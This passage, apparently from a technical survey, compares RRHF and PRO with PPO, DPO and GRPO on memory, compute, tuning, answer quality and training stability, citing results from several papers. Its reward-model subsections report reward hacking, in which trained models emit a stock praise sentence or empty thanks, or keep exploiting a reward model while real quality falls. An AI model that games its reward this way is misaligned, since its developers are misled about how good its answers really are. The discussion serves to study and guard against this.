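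On these figures, RRHF can train a 7-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB card, while PPO's four models have to be spread over several. This is the practical basis for the complaint that PPO needs an elaborate training platform. Yuan and colleagues mention that PPO's value model can be just an extra output layer on the policy. That reduces PPO's total memory to about 84 GB.

RRHF has to hold several responses in memory at once, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it uses more GPU memory per prompt than PPO. They could fit only one prompt on each GPU at a time, even though they truncated each prompt and response to 192 tokens, which limited six candidate responses to 1,152 tokens in total. With PRO's limit of 512 tokens, a list of five responses can reach 2,560 tokens.

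An engineer could avoid most of this crowding, because the ranking loss only scales each candidate's gradient by a single number, such as the −2, +1 and +1 in the RRHF example. The program could first compute all the scores without keeping activations, work out these numbers, and then run the training passes one candidate at a time. This would require one extra forward pass per candidate, adding a third to the compute for each epoch.

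### Tuning

Yuan and colleagues report that RRHF converged with the same settings as SFT. They also found that the average reward rose as the loss fell, so an engineer can roughly track the reward by watching the loss. Zheng and colleagues' PPO runs, by contrast, had smooth loss curves while the answers failed to improve.

RRHF moves some of the tuning from the training run to collecting candidate responses. When Yuan and colleagues replaced beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step, with random sampling, the reward improved by 0.07. That is almost half of what RRHF with beam search had gained over the original Alpaca. PRO adds other choices, such as the length of the lists, the models that write the extra responses, the constant 0.05 in the weight of the SFT term, and the scale of the rewards used in the temperature. Song and colleagues report no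 runs with other values of the constant.

Neither paper measured how much tuning PPO needs. Yuan and colleagues took their PPO settings from a trlX example for a different model with 6 billion parameters. OpenRLHF's example commands give a crude idea of the difference in complexity between SFT and PPO. The SFT command sets 20 options and the PPO command sets about 40, including separate learning rates for the policy and the value model. The value model's rate is 18 times the policy's.

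Offline methods have another advantage when an engineer needs several attempts. RRHF generates and scores its candidates only once, which takes the compute of about 20 training passes per prompt, and each three-epoch run then takes 18. PPO takes 23 for every run. After five runs the totals are about equal, and after that RRHF uses less compute. A team that expects many failed PPO runs would therefore save more compute with RRHF than a comparison of single runs suggests.

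### The comparison in 2026

Wang and colleagues still describe PPO-based RLHF as resource-intensive, but PPO is no longer the only online method to compare with. RLOO and GRPO have no value model, which reduces the 7-billion-parameter example from 140 GB to 84 GB. OpenRLHF also lets users drop the reference model by setting the KL coefficient to zero, and it accepts a program that checks answers in place of a reward model, though open-ended dialogue still needs a reward model. With both changes, only the model in training remains, as in RRHF, plus any copy of its weights that a separate generation program keeps.

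Better software has also made PPO's four models easier to handle. OpenRLHF's documentation describes a PPO run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which all four models share the eight GPUs of one machine. It describes the methods without a value model as using "less memory" but gives no measurement.

Generating responses remains the most compute-intensive part of online training, so researchers have tried to sample less. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* describes a variant of GRPO that samples two responses per prompt and matches the results of sampling 16 with much less compute. Another method listed there, A\*-PO, samples eight responses to each prompt before training to estimate a baseline, then only one at a time during training. Like RRHF, it moves most of the sampling out of the training loop. Its reported savings in time and memory over PPO and GRPO apply to tasks where an answer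 is either right or wrong.

Long reasoning, however, increases the compute needed for training. The index lists settings for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, of 16 responses per question and up to 32,768 tokens per response. Those responses can total up to 455 times the tokens in one of RRHF's six-candidate lists, so training hours measured on short chat answers in 2023 are a poor guide to such training. GRPO also still needs tuning. The index lists a clipping limit, which bounds how far each update can move a token's probability, of 10 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.2 for INTELLECT-2, another GRPO recipe.

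The simplest method for an engineer is often one that a maintained library already contains. Hugging Face's announcement *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes TRL as an open-source training library with 3 million downloads a month and more than 75 methods. TRL's stable trainers cover SFT, reward models, DPO, RLOO and GRPO. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation marks PPO as experimental and lists no trainer for RRHF or PRO. The announcement also compares the methods available in nine libraries and lists neither RRHF nor PRO for any of them, though its entry for TRL is open-ended. A GRPO run in TRL now takes about 15 lines of code, so the advantage of adding only 30 lines to an SFT script has largely gone.

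Parts of RRHF and PRO are still used under other names. SimPO, which TRL supports, compares pairs by their per-token scores and has no reference model. With a margin of zero and a scaling factor of 1, its loss is the same as PRO's ranking loss for two candidates without the temperature. TRL's trainer can also add an SFT term. Training on longer lists with PRO would require writing the loss. TRL also includes NCA, which was designed for several responses with explicit rewards, but only in a version for pairs.

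Two large published recipes, DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3, used methods other than RRHF and PRO, though other teams may still use them. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, then GRPO, then SFT on 600,000 reasoning samples selected from the model's own output and 200,000 other examples, and finally another round of reinforcement learning. The third stage resembles RRHF's SFT term, because the model imitates its own best responses, but it has no ranking loss. Tülu 3 used DPO with scores divided by length.

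A direct comparison would train the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same HH-RLHF prompts, with the same reward model, GPUs and maximum response length. It would cover PPO, RLOO with two and four samples, RRHF, PRO, and DPO on the best and worst candidates. Each method would get the same number of GPU-hours for trial runs, including generation, scoring and failed runs. Any payments for responses from outside models would also be counted. The comparison would measure the GPU-hours and peak memory each method needs to reach the same quality, as judged by people. Without a fixed quality target, a method could appear efficient only because it stopped improving early.

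## Quality compared with PPO

RRHF can replace PPO only if its answers are about as good. Yuan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, starting from three different models. They trained with both methods against the same public reward model, then used it to score the trained models' answers to test prompts. Less negative scores are better.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
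| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

RRHF and PPO tie when both start from Alpaca. RRHF averages −1.03 over three runs. With randomly sampled candidates, it scores −0.96, slightly better than PPO, which also sampled its responses randomly.

Starting from LLaMA, RRHF scores 0.28 higher than PPO, probably because it trained on better text. LLaMA had no instruction training, so its own answers were poor, and PPO learned only from those. RRHF also learned from the dataset's two responses to each prompt, which averaged −1.24 (chosen) and −1.48 (rejected). It reached −1.31 from LLaMA even when it trained only on those two responses.

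Yuan and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare answers from the Alpaca-based models. RRHF had 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses against the dataset's chosen responses, and 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses against PPO. Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF outperforms PPO here, but a lead of two wins is effectively a tie. Leaving out the ties, RRHF won 52% of the comparisons with PPO, and with so few votes the true share could be from about 39% to 65%. The labels were also noisy. On 30 pairs that the workers judged in common, two workers agreed only 57.7% of the time on average.

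An appendix to the RRHF paper reports a smaller test on film reviews. GPT-2 continues a review from its opening, and a sentiment classifier acts as the reward model, scoring positive reviews higher. Yuan and colleagues copied the set-up of an earlier benchmark that had tested PPO.

| Method | KL coefficient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 0.539 |
| PPO | 0 | 0.796 |
| RRHF, own samples | none | 0.799 |
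| RRHF, own samples + the real continuation | none | 0.861 |
| RRHF, sampling during training | 0 | 0.990 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.626 |
| RRHF, sampling during training | 0.1 | 0.635 |

Under the same conditions, RRHF and PPO again perform almost equally well. RRHF does better than PPO when it can also learn from the real continuation, as it did when starting from LLaMA, or when it samples during training with no KL penalty.

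### Training and testing on the same reward model

The model that scored 0.990 had learned to end different reviews with "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone." Something similar happened on HH-RLHF when RRHF sampled during training without a penalty. Its reward rose to 0.34, far above every other result, but its answers turned into friendly thanks with no content.

Yuan and colleagues used one reward model for training and testing so that RRHF and PPO would have the same target and could be compared fairly. But this comparison measures how well each method raises the reward model's score, and two models with equal scores can differ in quality if one exploits the reward model's errors. PPO runs have this problem too. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), ordinary PPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model kept raising its training reward after about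 10,000 steps while its win rate gradually fell. The evidence that RRHF matches PPO therefore comes mostly from the 100 human comparisons, which are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Song and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating PRO with a different reward model from the one that ranked its training lists. This is better evidence, but the two reward models could still share a bias, such as scoring longer answers higher.

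### How strong the PPO baselines were

PRO beats RLHF by a wider margin than RRHF does, but there is more reason to doubt its baseline. In this table, SFT means fine-tuning on the top-ranked candidate alone, and the evaluation reward runs from 0 to 100.

| Training lists | SFT | RLHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two HH-RLHF responses | 48.83 | 48.93 | 55.35 |
| Two HH-RLHF responses + Alpaca | 57.66 | 57.28 | 58.72 |
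| Two HH-RLHF responses + ChatGPT | 63.83 | 58.65 | 67.97 |

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is meant to improve on SFT, but RLHF scored 0.1 points above SFT on the original pairs, 0.4 below it on the lists with Alpaca's responses, and 5.2 below it on the lists with ChatGPT's. PRO's 6.4-point lead in the first row is therefore over an RLHF baseline that had barely improved on SFT. In the last row, PRO also had the advantage of training directly on ChatGPT's text, whereas reinforcement learning updates a model on its own responses.

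Song and colleagues give no settings for their RLHF runs, so poor tuning is only one possible explanation. They note that Rafailov and colleagues also found RLHF harder to tune than fine-tuning on best-of-n responses.

Song and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare responses from PRO, trained on the original pairs, with the dataset's chosen responses. They did not ask people to compare PRO with RLHF. GPT-4 preferred PRO 55% of the time and the chosen response 41% of the time. People preferred PRO 22.5% of the time and the chosen response 21.25% of the time, with ties in the remaining 56.25%. Those percentages fit a sample of 80 comparisons, in which PRO would have won 18 and lost 17. Song and colleagues conclude that both kinds of judge favour PRO, but the human result is another tie.

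Yuan and colleagues' PPO baseline raised Alpaca's reward by 0.15, so it did learn. But its settings came from a library example for another model, and it scored slightly below the −0.97 that the original Alpaca gets from best-of-4 sampling. Best-of-4 is a modest target, and PPO reached a higher peak than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so this PPO run probably stopped well before its limit.

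### A benchmark with a stronger PPO

Xu and colleagues put far more work into PPO. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and scored the results from 0 to 1 with a public 6.9-billion-parameter reward model not used in training. GPT-4 also compared each model's answers to 100 test prompts with the dataset's chosen responses and with the SFT model's answers. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The table gives wins and losses out of 100, and the rest are ties. Iterative DPO trains on new responses that the model itself generates and a reward model labels.

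| Method | Wins to losses against SFT | Wins to losses against chosen responses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58 to 13 | 57 to 22 | 0.718 |
| Iterative DPO | 54 to 13 | 55 to 27 | 0.678 |
| DPO | 53 to 16 | 55 to 24 | 0.611 |
| SFT | | | 0.532 |
| PRO | 34 to 33 | 37 to 37 | 0.529 |
| RRHF | 29 to 34 | 28 to 39 | 0.523 |

In this benchmark, RRHF and PRO do no better than SFT, and PPO beats both by a margin too wide to be noise, even with 100 prompts. PPO's lead over DPO is less certain. In direct human comparisons, PPO won 45 times and DPO 29, with 26 ties, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. PPO beat iterative DPO 38 to 33. Four people judged each pair, and GPT-4 agreed with the human verdicts about 60% of the time.

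The benchmark's main weakness for judging RRHF and PRO is that Xu and colleagues do not describe how they trained models with either method. They tuned DPO's batch size and reported its best result, and they picked PPO's best checkpoint on validation data, but it is unknown whether they took similar care with RRHF and PRO.

The result is unsurprising if RRHF learned only from the dataset's pairs, as DPO did. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, RRHF trained on those pairs alone scored slightly below the chosen responses, and it beat them 59 to 11 in human comparisons only after also training on Alpaca's samples. Pairs alone were still enough for RRHF to beat SFT there, scoring −1.31 to Alpaca-sft's −1.46, whereas Xu and colleagues did not find that RRHF beat SFT.

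Studies disagree more sharply about PRO. Song and colleagues found that PRO scored 6.5 points above SFT on the same pairs, also using a separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, while Xu and colleagues found that it scored 0.3 points below SFT on the equivalent scale. The studies used different generations of LLaMA, and their settings may also have differed. With one result on each side, PRO's gain over SFT on plain pairs is doubtful.

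### What improved PPO

Xu and colleagues attribute the strength of their PPO to three changes:

- Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the rewards.
- A larger batch, 512 responses by default compared with 64 in the baseline, makes each update less noisy.
- A moving reference model replaces the frozen one. Its parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's, so it slowly follows the policy. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from the SFT model.

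They added the changes one at a time on dialogue and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. The dialogue column gives the reward on HH-RLHF. The APPS columns give the share of problems a model solves when it can write up to five programs for each, and the CodeContest column gives the share solved with up to 1,000. The programming runs used Code Llama with 34 billion parameters.

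| Version | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On programming problems, baseline PPO made the model much worse than SFT, while PPO with all three changes made it clearly better. On dialogue, the baseline already gained 0.174 over SFT, and the three changes together added only 0.012. The lack of these changes cannot explain why Song and colleagues' RLHF run gained almost nothing on HH-RLHF, so something more basic probably went wrong in that run.

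On dialogue, the KL coefficient is more likely to cause trouble. PPO scored 0.705 with no penalty, 0.720 with a coefficient of 0.05, and 0.718 with the default of 0.1. At 0.2 it dropped to 0.629, losing about half of its gain over SFT. A coefficient borrowed from another model and reward model could easily be off by a factor of two, because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. Even at 0.2, though, PPO scored well above RRHF and PRO.

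The reward model's training data also matter. When Xu and colleagues used only the base batch of helpfulness comparisons, about a quarter of HH-RLHF, PPO's reward fell to 0.602.

The same study also tested PPO on tasks where it did not compare RRHF or PRO. SafeRLHF is a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons that label helpfulness and safety separately. Starting from Llama 2, PPO raised the share of safe answers from 52.1% to 99.5% and also made the answers more helpful, while DPO reached 95.8% and made them less helpful. On CodeContest's test set, with a stricter limit of ten submissions per problem, PPO solved 22.4% of problems and SFT solved 15.2%. The reward in the programming tasks came from running the code, so PPO had no learned reward model to exploit. PPO still needed a large model to beat SFT on these tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the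 introductory APPS problems and SFT solved 30.0%.

### Offline against online training since 2024

Later experiments mostly compare offline DPO with online methods, so they bear on RRHF and PRO only indirectly. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found a clear advantage for online training that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain on its own. Models trained offline became better than models trained online at telling which of two responses was better, but they wrote worse responses. RRHF resembles the offline models in that its per-token scores were much better than the PPO model's at picking the preferred response, yet people saw no difference between the two models' answers.

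Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to RRHF's set-up in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write several responses to each prompt, scored these with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model, while the other versions drew new ones from the current model at every step or every few steps. The comparison also includes GRPO, the method in it most closely related to PPO. GPT-4 judges the answers on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A program checks the answers on the mathematics test, MATH500, and training on mathematics used the same kind of checker instead of the reward model.

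| Method | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard score | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 32.0 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4 | 53.7% |
| DPO, new samples every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1 | 57.2% |
| DPO, new samples every step | 83.1% | 62.8 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1 | 58.1% |

Offline training helped, but online training helped much more, and sampling every ten steps was almost as good as sampling at every step. The chat experiment may overstate the gap between offline and online training because it used only 1,000 prompts. One pass over them took 32 steps, so an offline run of the full 1,500 steps would have made about 47 passes over the same responses, compared with three in RRHF's usual run.

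Offline RRHF and PRO train on candidate responses that do not improve with the model, which seems to be what holds offline DPO back. The remedy of drawing new candidates during training also seems to work for RRHF, at least by its own reward model's score. Yuan and colleagues' online version, which did this every 32 steps, outscored both offline RRHF and PPO with a KL penalty. Nobody has shown that people prefer the online version's answers.

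Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offer a partly different explanation. They relabelled HH-RLHF with a reward model that stood in for human judgement, then trained Pythia models with offline and iterative DPO on the same preferences. After three rounds, iterative DPO's average win rate against the starting model and the chosen responses was 72.7%, and offline DPO's was 63.3%. Iterative DPO trains a separate preference model to label its new samples, and this model predicted preferences more accurately than the DPO model's own likelihoods did. Using this model's predicted probabilities as training labels for offline DPO, with no new samples, raised the win rate to 68.0%, about halfway to the iterative result.

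RRHF and PRO, like online methods, learn from a reward model when one ranks their responses. Comparisons between online methods and DPO trained on raw human labels may therefore exaggerate how far RRHF and PRO trail online methods. But Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO also learned from a reward model's scores and still trailed by almost 30 points on AlpacaEval, so training on new samples must matter too.

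The benefit of new samples depends on the model that labels them. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test after flipping some of the preference labels. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still led offline DPO, but by a smaller margin, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, which makes the labels little better than random, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%.

PPO does not always beat offline training by much. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports PPO runs with 17 different reward models, all starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The best run beat the published DPO version of that model, but with most of the decent reward models PPO only matched it. PPO can also fail badly without safeguards against reward hacking. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, ordinary PPO exploited the reward model on three of four base models, and its win rate on Gemma2-9B fell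 to zero. PPO with a reshaped reward stayed stable on Gemma2-9B and outperformed DPO on Gemma2-2B. A comparison with ordinary PPO on Gemma2-9B could therefore put RRHF far ahead, mostly because PPO lacked this safeguard.

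## Stability: what keeps the model from degrading

A ranking loss depends on the differences between scores, so training can lower it by raising the good response's score or by lowering the scores of the bad ones. Responses A, B and C from the earlier examples have per-token scores of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.0 and are ranked in that order from best to worst. Raising A by 0.5 gives −0.7, −0.9 and −1.0, while lowering B and C by 0.5 gives −1.2, −1.4 and −1.5. The gaps are the same in both cases, so RRHF's ranking loss falls from 0.50 to 0 either way, and PRO's loss, without its temperature, falls from 1.92 to 1.58.

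Raising A increases the model's typical probability for a token of A from 30% to 50%. Lowering B and C instead leaves A at 30% and cuts the typical token probability from 41% to 25% for B and from 37% to 22% for C. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so the probability B and C lose goes to other tokens. The ranking loss does not control which tokens gain it, and they may be nonsense.

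Lowering the probability of a rejected response does the most harm when most of its text is good. If a response is grammatical and relevant but contains one wrong fact, the ranking loss also lowers the probability of ordinary phrases that the model needs for its good answers. Scores can also fall further than they can rise. A's per-token score can rise by at most 1.2, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero, while the scores of B and C can fall without limit.

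RRHF and PRO rely on the SFT term to keep the model from degrading, while PPO and DPO rely on a reference model. Another option is to limit how far training may lower the probability of the rejected responses.

### Why good and bad responses move together

Every response depends on the same parameters, so a training step on one response changes the likelihood of others. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the result gradient entanglement. (They are a different group from the inventors of RRHF.) Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. One small DPO step then changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

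$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx C\left(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is positive and the same in both formulas. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far a step that raises one response also raises the other. The gap between the responses never shrinks, but nothing guarantees that the preferred response rises or that the rejected one falls. These made-up values, with $C = 1$, show the possible outcomes.

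| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

In the middle row, the loss falls even though the good response becomes less likely, which is harmful. The last row is a problem for safety training because the harmful answer becomes more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues observed both patterns on a summarization dataset. The rejected response often had the larger gradient, which makes both log-probabilities fall. They also show, in simplified settings, that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens. Pairs that differ in one wrong fact are therefore among the most likely to show these patterns.

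Their general version of the argument covers losses on length-normalized scores and losses with an extra term for the preferred response, so it extends to RRHF and PRO on pairs. The SFT term adds a push along $g_w$. If this push is $\lambda$ times as strong as the ranking loss's push on the preferred response, the formulas for the preferred and dispreferred responses become $(1+\lambda)\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$ and $(1+\lambda)\,g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$. In the middle row of the table, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives changes of +1 and −1.5, so the preferred response rises and the other falls, as intended. With $\lambda = 1$ the changes are +3 and +1, so both responses rise.

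RRHF and PRO have much larger values of $\lambda$ than this, because their SFT terms sum over tokens while their ranking losses average over them. For two responses of 100 tokens each, $\lambda$ is 100 for a misordered pair in RRHF. In PRO without its temperature, $\lambda$ is 10 when the two scores are equal. At these values, the SFT term should almost guarantee that the best candidate becomes more likely, but a rejected response that resembles it may become more likely too.

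Yuan, Zeng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first divides each gradient by its own norm. The middle row then gives +0.33 and −0.5, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality ensures that the probability of the preferred response never falls and that of the rejected one never rises. The second works on selected tokens, since the gradients of individual tokens may overlap little even when those of the whole responses overlap a lot.

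### PRO without its SFT term

Song and colleagues tested how much PRO depends on its safeguards by removing the SFT term, the reward-gap temperature, or both. They measured text quality with BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. Each cell gives BLEU first and the evaluation reward second.

| Version of PRO | Two HH-RLHF responses | Two HH-RLHF responses + Alpaca | Two HH-RLHF responses + ChatGPT |
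|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 21.54 / 55.35 | 22.11 / 58.72 | 23.07 / 67.97 |
| No temperature | 21.41 / 55.04 | 21.34 / 58.40 | 22.98 / 68.40 |
| No SFT term | 9.85 / 53.25 | 18.29 / 59.71 | 21.84 / 67.84 |
| Neither | 5.14 / 46.17 | 2.05 / 32.33 | 6.25 / 43.16 |

Without either safeguard, a model trained with PRO collapses. On the lists with Alpaca's responses, it ended up worse than LLaMA before any fine-tuning, which had a BLEU of 13.13 and a reward of 38.94.

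The reward does not reliably reveal this degradation. On the original pairs, the version without safeguards had less than half of untrained LLaMA's BLEU but a higher reward, 46.17 against 38.94. Most of that gain came from the helpfulness prompts, including one set where it scored 42.97 against LLaMA's 31.71. Rewards on the harmlessness prompts can also stay high when the model collapses, because garbled text is seldom harmful. With ChatGPT's responses in the lists, the version without safeguards scored 69.61 on these prompts, close to the full loss's 73.08, while its reward on one set of helpfulness prompts fell from 64.78 to 33.92.

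Removing only the temperature barely lowers performance. Removing only the SFT term does little harm on lists of three responses, but on pairs it more than halves BLEU while the reward drops by only about 2 points. Song and colleagues think the temperature protects the model by keeping the penalty small when responses have nearly equal scores.

The formula suggests another reason, which also explains the difference between pairs and longer lists. RRHF's ranking loss and PRO's without the temperature do not change if every score falls by the same amount, so they do not penalize the model for making the whole list less likely. The temperature adds this penalty for lists of three or more, because it multiplies the winner's score by the widest reward gap and the scores of middling candidates by smaller ones. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, PRO's loss with the temperature is 2.59, and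 it rises to 3.33 if all three per-token scores fall by 1. In a list of two, both scores get the same multiplier, so only the SFT term penalizes a general decline.

This is an inference from the published formula, and Song and colleagues did not test it. The added responses probably did not protect the model by themselves, because the bottom row of the table shows that it also collapsed with longer lists when both safeguards were missing. The temperature must also help in some other way on pairs, where it raised BLEU from 5.14 to 9.85 without the SFT term.

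On pairs, the SFT term has a weight of only 0.05. The term sums over tokens, so it still outweighs the plain ranking loss when the best response is long, which is probably why such a small weight is enough. With both safeguards, PRO's BLEU on the original pairs was 21.54, close to plain SFT's 21.80. In the same experiment, RRHF scored 20.91 and DPO 22.62. BLEU is a rough measure because a good answer can use different words from the reference, so gaps of about one point mean little.

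### A bound on the rejected scores

Mathematics is a harder test of the SFT term, because the working in a wrong solution is often mostly correct. Wang, Li and colleagues trained four LLaMA models by fine-tuning on reference solutions, and this fine-tuning served as the SFT term. Adding the ranking loss from either RRHF or PRO lowered accuracy in all four models. Average accuracy was 24.83% with fine-tuning alone, 21.00% with PRO's loss added and 10.00% with RRHF's.

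They attribute the degradation to the gradients. All the losses lower the probability of the worse response in each pair and differ only in how strongly they do so.

| Loss | Downward push on the worse response | What reduces the push |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 1 | It stops once the pair is in the right order |
| DPO, ranking version | At most $\beta$ | It shrinks as the better response gains on the worse one relative to the reference model |
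| PRO | At most the reward gap | It is usually weaker when the two rewards are close |

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that weakening the penalty on lower-ranked responses is not enough, because much of the text it makes less likely is sound. In their RRHF runs, even a ranking weight of 0.1 left accuracy below that of plain fine-tuning. In DPO, a small $\beta$ also weakens the training signal that makes good responses more likely.

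Their analysis of DPO is the weakest part of the argument. They write its loss with per-token scores, but DPO uses the total log-probability, so their formula understates how strongly DPO acts on long responses. They also did not run DPO, because they found no official public code for its ranking version.

The detached constraint, one of two proposed constraints, treats the worse response's score as a constant when computing the gradient, so training can only raise the better response's score. In the RRHF example with A, B and C, the gradients on the scores would change from −2, +1 and +1 to −2, 0 and 0. A's score still rises until it passes the others, but the loss no longer pushes B's and C's scores down.

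The boundary constraint allows some lowering. For correct solutions $p$ and incorrect solutions $n$, with per-token scores $s_p$ and $s_n$, the loss is

$$L = \log\Big\{1+\sum_{p}\sum_{n}\Big[e^{\,s_n-s_p}+e^{\,T-s_n}\Big]\Big\}$$

The first exponential lowers $s_n$ and the second raises it. They balance at $s_n = (T+s_p)/2$. Wang, Li and colleagues set $T$ so that this boundary lies $\beta$ below the lowest-scoring correct solution (this $\beta$ is neither DPO's $\beta$ nor the SFT weight). If that solution scores −0.50 and $\beta$ is 0.15, the boundary is −0.65. The loss then pushes an incorrect solution at −0.60 down and one at −0.90 back up. For ranked lists, each candidate's boundary lies below the lowest score among the candidates ranked above it.

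The next table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained on the ranked school mathematics solutions described earlier. Ranking accuracy is how often the model gives a correct solution a higher per-token score than an incorrect one. Perplexity measures how improbable correct solutions are under the trained model when it has not trained on them, and lower is better. RRHF and PRO use the detached constraint, and Wang, Li and colleagues' loss uses the boundary constraint.

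| Ranking loss | Constraint | Answer accuracy | Ranking accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20.82% | 68.72% | 1.60 |
| RRHF | No | 7.51% | 87.44% | 1.80 |
| RRHF | Yes | 25.53% | 79.89% | 1.35 |
| PRO | No | 18.73% | 86.58% | 2.34 |
| PRO | Yes | 25.82% | 80.34% | 1.45 |
| Their own loss | No | 7.03% | 88.89% | 7.81 |
| Their own loss | Yes | 26.08% | 81.36% | 1.37 |

Without a constraint, the models became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones but worse at solving problems. Their perplexity rose, which shows that correct solutions became less likely along with incorrect ones. In an example from Wang, Li and colleagues, the model trained on their own loss without the constraint ends its solution with a string of repeated, meaningless divisions. Perplexity did not track accuracy exactly, since PRO had a higher perplexity than RRHF but much better accuracy.

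In two further runs, detaching only the lowest-ranked candidates gave 12.57% accuracy, and detaching every worse response gave 25.68%. Most of the damage therefore came from lowering the probability of the middle-ranked candidates, which are most likely to contain sound reasoning.

PRO's temperature also matters. Without a constraint, adding the temperature raised accuracy from 7.18% to 18.73%. With the detached constraint, it made almost no difference, raising accuracy only from 25.43% to 25.84%. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the temperature helps by lowering the scores of bad responses in a more reasonable proportion. But the temperature also resists a general fall in scores, which would produce the same result.

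The constraints repair the ranking losses, but the ranking itself may then contribute little. Fine-tuning on the model's correct solutions, with no ranking loss, reached 25.09% accuracy. The best constrained loss was only one point higher, and the fine-tuning result varied by more than a point between runs. When Wang, Li and colleagues labelled solutions only as right or wrong, on three reasoning datasets and with four models, the constrained losses averaged between 0.2 points below and 0.6 points above this simple fine-tuning. This is not surprising, because a detached ranking loss is close to imitating the better responses. The boundary constraint also brings back a setting to tune, since accuracy rose and then fell as they raised $\beta$ from −0.8 to 0.8.

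The same ranking loss was harmless in dialogue. On HH-RLHF, Yuan and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model to measure the perplexity of text from RRHF, and found it was 14.37 with the ranking loss and 14.74 without it. It is unclear from the experiments why the loss did no harm here, but the task or the scaling of the SFT term could be the reason.

### A counterexample with three responses

The ranking loss does not control where the probability taken from lower-ranked answers goes. Xu and colleagues show this for DPO with a prompt that has three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only training pair ranks the first answer above the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for these two, DPO's loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero. The trained model can therefore give the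 first answer a probability of 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9, even though the third appears in no training pair and the reference model never gives it.

The same test works on the other losses. Suppose each answer is one token long, so that its per-token score equals its log-probability. The table compares Xu and colleagues' bad solution with the sensible one, in which the first answer has probability 1.

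| Term | At 0.1, 0, 0.9 | At 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's KL divergence from the reference model | Infinite | 0.69 |
| DPO loss | 0 | 0 |
| RRHF ranking loss | 0 | 0 |
| RRHF SFT term | 2.30 | 0 |
| PRO ranking loss | 0 | 0 |
| PRO SFT term, with its weight of 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |

PPO rules out the bad solution through its penalty on drift, but this depends on the reference model giving the third answer a probability of exactly zero. The ranking losses of RRHF and PRO fail exactly as DPO does, but the SFT term rules out the bad solution because the total loss reaches zero only when the first answer has probability 1. This does not depend on the reference model, since the SFT term does not use one.

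The SFT term gives weaker protection for real text. A 100-token answer with a per-token score of −0.5 has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so nearly all the probability remains on other responses even when the SFT term is well optimized. The term protects the model only because raising the probability of one good answer tends to raise that of similar ones, which the toy example doesn't have.

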